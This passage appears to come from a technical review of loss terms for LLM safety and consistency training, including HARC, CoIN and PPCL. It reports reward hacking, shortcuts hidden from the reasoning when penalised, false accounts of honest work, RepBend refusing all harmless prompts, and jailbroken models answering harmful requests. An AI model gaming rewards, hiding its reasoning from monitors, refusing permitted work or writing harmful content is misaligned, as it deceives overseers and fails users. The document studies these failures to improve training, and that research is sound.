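| OGPSA | Safety | Performance on the chosen general data | One mix of safety and general data |
| Null-space projection | Safety | Layer outputs on the chosen general text | KL penalty, at weights of 0 and 0.1 |

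Prioritising the safety gradient, as SafeGrad does, makes sense when the other training data may come from an attacker. A developer who trusts that data and worries about a clumsy, over-cautious model has more reason to constrain the safety gradient instead. This limits how safe the model can become, since the projection may remove some of what the safety data would teach.

None of the four papers compares its method with a weighted sum with a tuned weight in its main experiments. Xin and colleagues found the same gap in the earlier literature, where many of the reported gains disappeared after better tuning. The safety methods may still be useful, because SafeGrad in particular solves a problem that the 2022 tests did not cover. Yi and colleagues could run the missing comparison in ten short runs of 1,000 customer examples each, by switching off the projection, keeping the KL loss, and trying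 five values of $\rho$ at harmful shares of 5% and 25%. If one value kept the harmful score near 4 at both shares without lowering task accuracy, the projection would be unnecessary.

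## When a term is satisfied and the behaviour does not follow

Methods that adjust loss weights or gradients help training to lower several losses at once. But a developer who adds a loss term usually wants a change in behaviour, such as a model that declines harmful requests or that gives the same answer when a user rephrases a question. To expect this from the term, the developer has to accept three premises:

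1. Training lowers the quantity that the term measures, such as the error of a safety label.
2. That quantity governs the behaviour, so the behaviour improves when the quantity falls.
3. The link between the quantity and the behaviour also holds on new inputs.

A loss weight changes only how strongly training lowers the quantity its term measures. If that quantity does not influence the behaviour, or stops influencing it on unfamiliar inputs, no value of the weight will help.

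### A perfect safety head on an unsafe model

A model's safety head could label every prompt correctly without affecting the model's written answers. When a user requests something dangerous, the head would give a probability of nearly 1 that the request is harmful, and the model would still answer it in full.

Suppose a model's final hidden state consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The language-modelling head uses only $a$, and the safety head uses only $b$, which is 10 for harmful prompts and −10 for harmless ones. The safety head then gives the correct label a probability of 0.99995, so the safety loss is 0.00005, but the next-token probabilities don't depend on $b$.

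Training on $L_{\text{LM}} + \beta L_{\text{safe}}$ doesn't rule out this model. Its safety loss is practically zero, and its language-modelling loss can be the lowest achievable. A model that minimises both terms also minimises their weighted sum for any positive $\beta$. Refusing could even raise the combined loss. If the training text contains an answer to a harmful request, and a tendency to refuse lowers the probability of the answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.05, the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 3.00.

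In a real model the two heads share layers, so training the safety head may change the text as a side effect. The combined loss doesn't determine whether this makes refusals more or less likely, which may be one reason KARMA, by its own definition, rejected only 12.4% of unsafe queries. *ShieldHead* avoids the problem by leaving other software to act on the score. Linking the label and the text inside the model requires a loss term that depends on what the model writes after a harmful prompt, such as cross-entropy on written refusals.

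### Similar hidden states for rephrased questions

Language models often answer the same question differently when the wording changes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, added a contrastive term called CoIN to reduce this. They reasoned that a model will answer two phrasings of an instruction more consistently if their hidden states are similar.

In CoIN, a matching pair has the same input and the same correct answer, but different instructions. A non-match has the same instruction with a different input and answer, so the model can't separate the two by wording alone. The hidden state comes from the last token of the whole text, including the answer. The combined loss is

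$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \max\Big(\lambda,\; \frac{L_{\text{LM}}}{L_{\text{align}}}\Big)\,L_{\text{align}}$$

with $\lambda = 1000$ and a temperature of 0.05. Training treats the ratio as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Yan and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as an upper bound on the contrastive weight, but the maximum in the formula makes it a lower bound. If the language-modelling loss is 1 and the contrastive loss is 0.01, the ratio is 100 and would make the two terms equal. The printed formula uses 1,000 instead, so the contrastive term contributes 10.

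"Contrastive Instruction Tuning" (CoIN) fine-tuned Alpaca with a contrastive term and tested it on ten datasets with unseen instructions. CoIN improved average accuracy by 2.5% over fine-tuning on the same data without that term. The tasks themselves were not new, so the experiment didn't test whether the benefit extends to new tasks.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) ran that test in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained four models on 48 datasets, each with several phrasings of the question, and tested them on 11 datasets from task types not in the training data. They compared CoIN with PPCL, a method that penalises inconsistent outputs, and with four ways of arranging the training data that add no loss term. The table gives the average score over all phrasings, followed by the score on the worst phrasing. The score, Rouge-L, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an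 answer match those of the correct one.

| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing per dataset | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| All phrasings, shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| All phrasings, one per batch | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
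| All phrasings of an example in the same batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

On three of the four models, training on varied phrasings clearly improved results, and the extra loss terms mostly added nothing further. CoIN had the best average only on Qwen3 8B, where it beat plain shuffling by 0.005. That lead disappears when the model is scored only on whether it ranks the correct answer above the alternatives, and all the methods then score within 0.3 points of each other. CoIN also did best on the worst phrasing for Llama 3.1 8B, but training on a single phrasing came close.

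To find out why CoIN helped so little, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the quantity it trains. They took the similarity between two phrasings of the same example and subtracted the average similarity between different examples. They measured this at the end of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, and at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to write.

| Model | End of answer, CoIN | End of answer, best other method | End of prompt, CoIN | End of prompt, best other method |
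|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.757 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.736 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.779 | 0.016 | 0.210 | 0.260 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.790 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.132 |

CoIN had a very large effect on hidden states at the end of the answer and almost none on those at the end of the prompt. A hidden state can influence only later tokens, so changes at the end of the answer come too late to improve it. The gradient also reaches earlier tokens, so training could have changed their hidden states too. That was probably unnecessary for reducing the contrastive loss, because the text already contains the correct answer, which is the same in matching pairs and different in non-matching pairs.

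At the end of the answer, CoIN's figures were nearly as high on new kinds of task as on held-out examples of the old ones (0.779 against 0.791 for Llama 3.2 1B, for instance). The quantity generalised well, but it had little to do with how the model chose its answer. Sadrieh and Štefánik's conclusion that CoIN's objective fails to generalise beyond the training setting therefore doesn't quite describe the problem. Vompa and colleagues found a similar gap on their puzzles, where a probe became far more accurate while the written answers did not improve.

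### Consistent probabilities

PPCL works on the model's output, which is closer to the behaviour that matters. It trains on two phrasings of each question with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + L_{\text{rephrased}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{JS}}$$

The first two terms are ordinary language-modelling losses. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output probabilities for the two phrasings, which is zero when they are identical and at most 0.69. If the model splits its probability between "yes" and "no", giving "yes" 0.9 after one phrasing and 0.1 after the other, the divergence is 0.37. If it gives "yes" 0.9 after both, the divergence is zero, even if the correct answer is "no".

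Results for Llama 3.2 1B show two separate problems. The middle columns give the divergence between phrasings, so lower means more consistent.

| Training | Divergence, familiar tasks | Divergence, new tasks | Worst-phrasing score, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing per dataset | 0.0466 | 0.0325 | 0.210 |
| All phrasings, shuffled | 0.0145 | 0.0375 | 0.310 |
| All phrasings, one per batch | 0.0148 | 0.0344 | 0.363 |
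| PPCL | 0.0112 | 0.0400 | 0.316 |

Of the four models, the one trained with PPCL was the most consistent on familiar tasks and the least consistent on new ones. Consistency also did not reliably indicate quality, since the model trained on one phrasing was the most consistent on new tasks but had by far the lowest score on the worst phrasing.

On the Qwen models, the term didn't reduce divergence more than the alternatives did. For Qwen3 0.6B, divergence on familiar tasks was 0.0167 with PPCL and 0.0144 with plain shuffling. Training on varied phrasings already makes a model more consistent, so an explicit penalty adds little.

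### Whether better weights would have helped

Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate for each model and loss, but they took CoIN's temperature and its weight of 1,000 from Yan and colleagues without tuning them. They tuned PPCL's weight only on the two smallest models. They acknowledge that tuning every weight for every model might narrow the gaps.

CoIN scored 0.020 to 0.025 below plain shuffling on the two smallest models. Lowering the weight on its contrastive term could well help, because a weaker term might interfere less with the language-modelling loss. Raising the weight would achieve little. If a match is 0.78 more similar than a non-match, then at a temperature of 0.05 the non-match adds about 0.0000002 to the contrastive loss, or 0.0002 after multiplying by 1,000. Further training can hardly reduce the term, yet the hidden states at the end of the prompt have barely changed.

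For PPCL there is a sweep on Qwen3 0.6B, with runs of only 2,000 steps:

| Weight on the divergence | Average score | Worst phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.509 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.359 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.353 | 0.110 |

Raising the weight over a hundredfold range slightly improved the score on the worst phrasing and slightly lowered the average score. At a weight of 100, the model collapsed. No weight came close to the average of 0.563 and worst-phrasing score of 0.449 that the same model reached with one phrasing per batch. The short runs explain little of this gap, since PPCL's full-length run reached only 0.521 and 0.368.

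None of the methods solved the original problem. Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst phrasing was still 40% to 57% of performance.

### Harmful content that the hidden states register

Chua, Wu and colleagues (*HARC*, 2026) found a real case that resembles the imagined model with the perfect safety head. They subtracted the average hidden state for 300 harmless prompts from the average for 300 harmful ones, at two positions. The difference at the last token of the user's request is what they call the harmfulness direction, and the difference just after the request, where the model is about to reply, is the refusal direction. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are nearly at right angles, so a prompt can score high on one and low on the other.

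They then examined successful jailbreaks of three kinds. While the model was reading these prompts, its hidden states scored low on harmfulness, on refusal, or on both. Once it began to write the harmful answer, the harmfulness score rose, strongly for two kinds of jailbreak and moderately for the third. The hidden states therefore contained information that the text was harmful while the model went on writing it. (Chua and colleagues found the direction for this stage by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may partly reflect the subject of the text.)

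For the two kinds with the strong rise, the refusal score also rose, but the model still complied. Chua and colleagues think the signal comes too late to change an answer the model has already begun.

Their method, HARC, is meant to tie recognition to refusal. It trains LoRA adapters on four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{response}} + 10\,L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{refusal}}$$

The refusal term is cross-entropy on a written refusal after a harmful prompt. The KL term keeps the model's next-token probabilities on harmless conversations close to the original's, and Chua and colleagues gave it the largest weight because they consider general ability the easiest thing to damage. The prompt term uses the cosines between the hidden states and the two directions, $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$. For a harmful prompt it is

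$$\max(0,\; 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

and for a harmless one it is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$. The response term has the same form but uses the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the reply. A harmful prompt with cosines of 0.4 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Because training changes the hidden states, the software recomputes the directions every 200 steps.

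This formula adds a penalty for a low harmfulness score to a penalty for a low refusal score, so the pressure to raise the refusal score does not depend on the harmfulness score. The two scores rise together because training raises both on the same harmful prompts. Only an experiment can show whether this generalises to an unfamiliar jailbreak.

Chua and colleagues tested four kinds of jailbreak, with 100 harmful requests for each. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The attack success rate they report is the average of these ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and not a share of answers. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model declined.

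| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, harm | Llama 3.1 8B, over-refusal | Qwen2.5 7B, harm | Qwen2.5 7B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Cross-entropy only | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

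HARC reduced harm by more than three quarters on both models and also lowered over-refusal. The average of five tests of general ability barely changed. These results are much better than CoIN's, probably because HARC's terms act on hidden states that come before most of the reply, and its refusal term trains the reply itself.

On larger models, over-refusal got worse instead. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, harm fell from 0.523 to 0.148, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on CoCoNot. Chua and colleagues describe this as close to the original model, which understates the increase.

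### Removing HARC's terms one at a time

In the appendix that Chua and colleagues describe as an ablation of the loss weights, they only switch terms on and off. Each weight is either zero or the value they chose, so the results can't show how sensitive HARC is to the size of any weight. The harm scores in the appendix cover three of the four kinds of jailbreak.

| Terms in the loss | Llama, harm | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen, harm | Qwen, over-refusal |
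|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| With KL | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| With KL and prompt term | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| With KL and response term | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| All four | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Adding the KL term reduces needless refusals but increases harmful answers. Adding the prompt term then improves both measures on both models, which is good evidence that the quantity it trains influences behaviour. The evidence for using the prompt and response terms together is weaker. On Llama, the version with all four terms does no better on harm than the one without the response term, and over-refusal differs by a single prompt. On Qwen, it does slightly worse on harm and better on over-refusal, by seven or eight prompts.

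HARC protected against some jailbreaks better than others. On Llama, the harm score fell to between 0.01 and 0.06 for the three kinds it handled best, but only from 0.350 to 0.290 for the fourth, CodeAttack. On Qwen, the CodeAttack score fell only from 0.417 to 0.340. The hidden states for CodeAttack prompts look much like those for harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues argue that the prompt term can only strengthen a signal that is already there, so it has almost no gradient on these prompts.

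Their formula implies the opposite. The gradient of a cosine with respect to the hidden state is largest when the cosine is zero, and about 8% smaller when the cosine is 0.4. If the training data had included CodeAttack prompts, the prompt term would have trained the model strongly on them. A simpler explanation is that the data contained none, and that what the model learned from other harmful requests did not carry over to them. Chua and colleagues suggest including such prompts when computing the directions, but including them in the training batches seems at least as important.

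### A low harm score from a model that refuses everything

RepBend had the opposite failure. Its harm score of 0.019 on Qwen2.5 7B is the lowest in the comparison, but the model also refused every harmless prompt in both XSTest and CoCoNot. (The score would mean that 1.9% of answers were harmful if each of those got the worst rating, or 7.6% if each got only the second-mildest.)

RepBend moves the hidden states of harmful text away from their original positions. In the version Chua and colleagues used, the combined loss subtracts half the squared distance, with no upper limit, so training can always lower the loss by moving them further. HARC's terms, by contrast, fall to zero once the cosines reach their targets. An unlimited term could easily damage the model's replies to harmless prompts too. The other terms in RepBend's loss are meant to prevent this, and the experiment doesn't show which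 part failed.

A developer who tested only harmful requests, general knowledge and mathematics would have chosen a model that was useless as an assistant. It scored 0.763 on MMLU, against the original's 0.764, and 0.796 on GSM8K, against 0.808, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell from 0.536 to 0.004.

This result may be unfair to RepBend. Chua and colleagues rewrote it from the published description because the original training script did not work with their software, and they report a single seed. They also told the judge to count off-topic and empty replies as refusals, so some of the 100% may be broken text, though that is no better for the user than a refusal.

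### When training acts on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, and the models sometimes pass the check without doing the task. A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward when this happens. The penalty works like a loss term, with its size as the weight.

If the penalty depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, training changes the reasoning too. Google estimated the effect of training on written reasoning from a small run that was not part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

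Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

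A simple model explains why a larger penalty need not help. Suppose a task is too hard to solve honestly, a shortcut earns a reward of 1, and the penalty $w$ applies only if the reasoning mentions the shortcut:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | $1 - w$ |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 1 |

The silent shortcut receives the highest reward for every positive $w$. Raising $w$ increases the penalty for openness but leaves the reward for the shortcut unchanged. A penalty for shortcuts detected in the solution itself would also change the last row.

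In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although it comes from comparing two runs.

A penalty applied only to a model's final output may also affect its reasoning. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in toy environments where researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning too.

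A penalty with a different purpose can have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which keeps a model's text close to what it would have written before the training. The models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem, possibly because an account of honest work is closer to the original model's text than an account of cheating, so the penalty favours it even when it is false.
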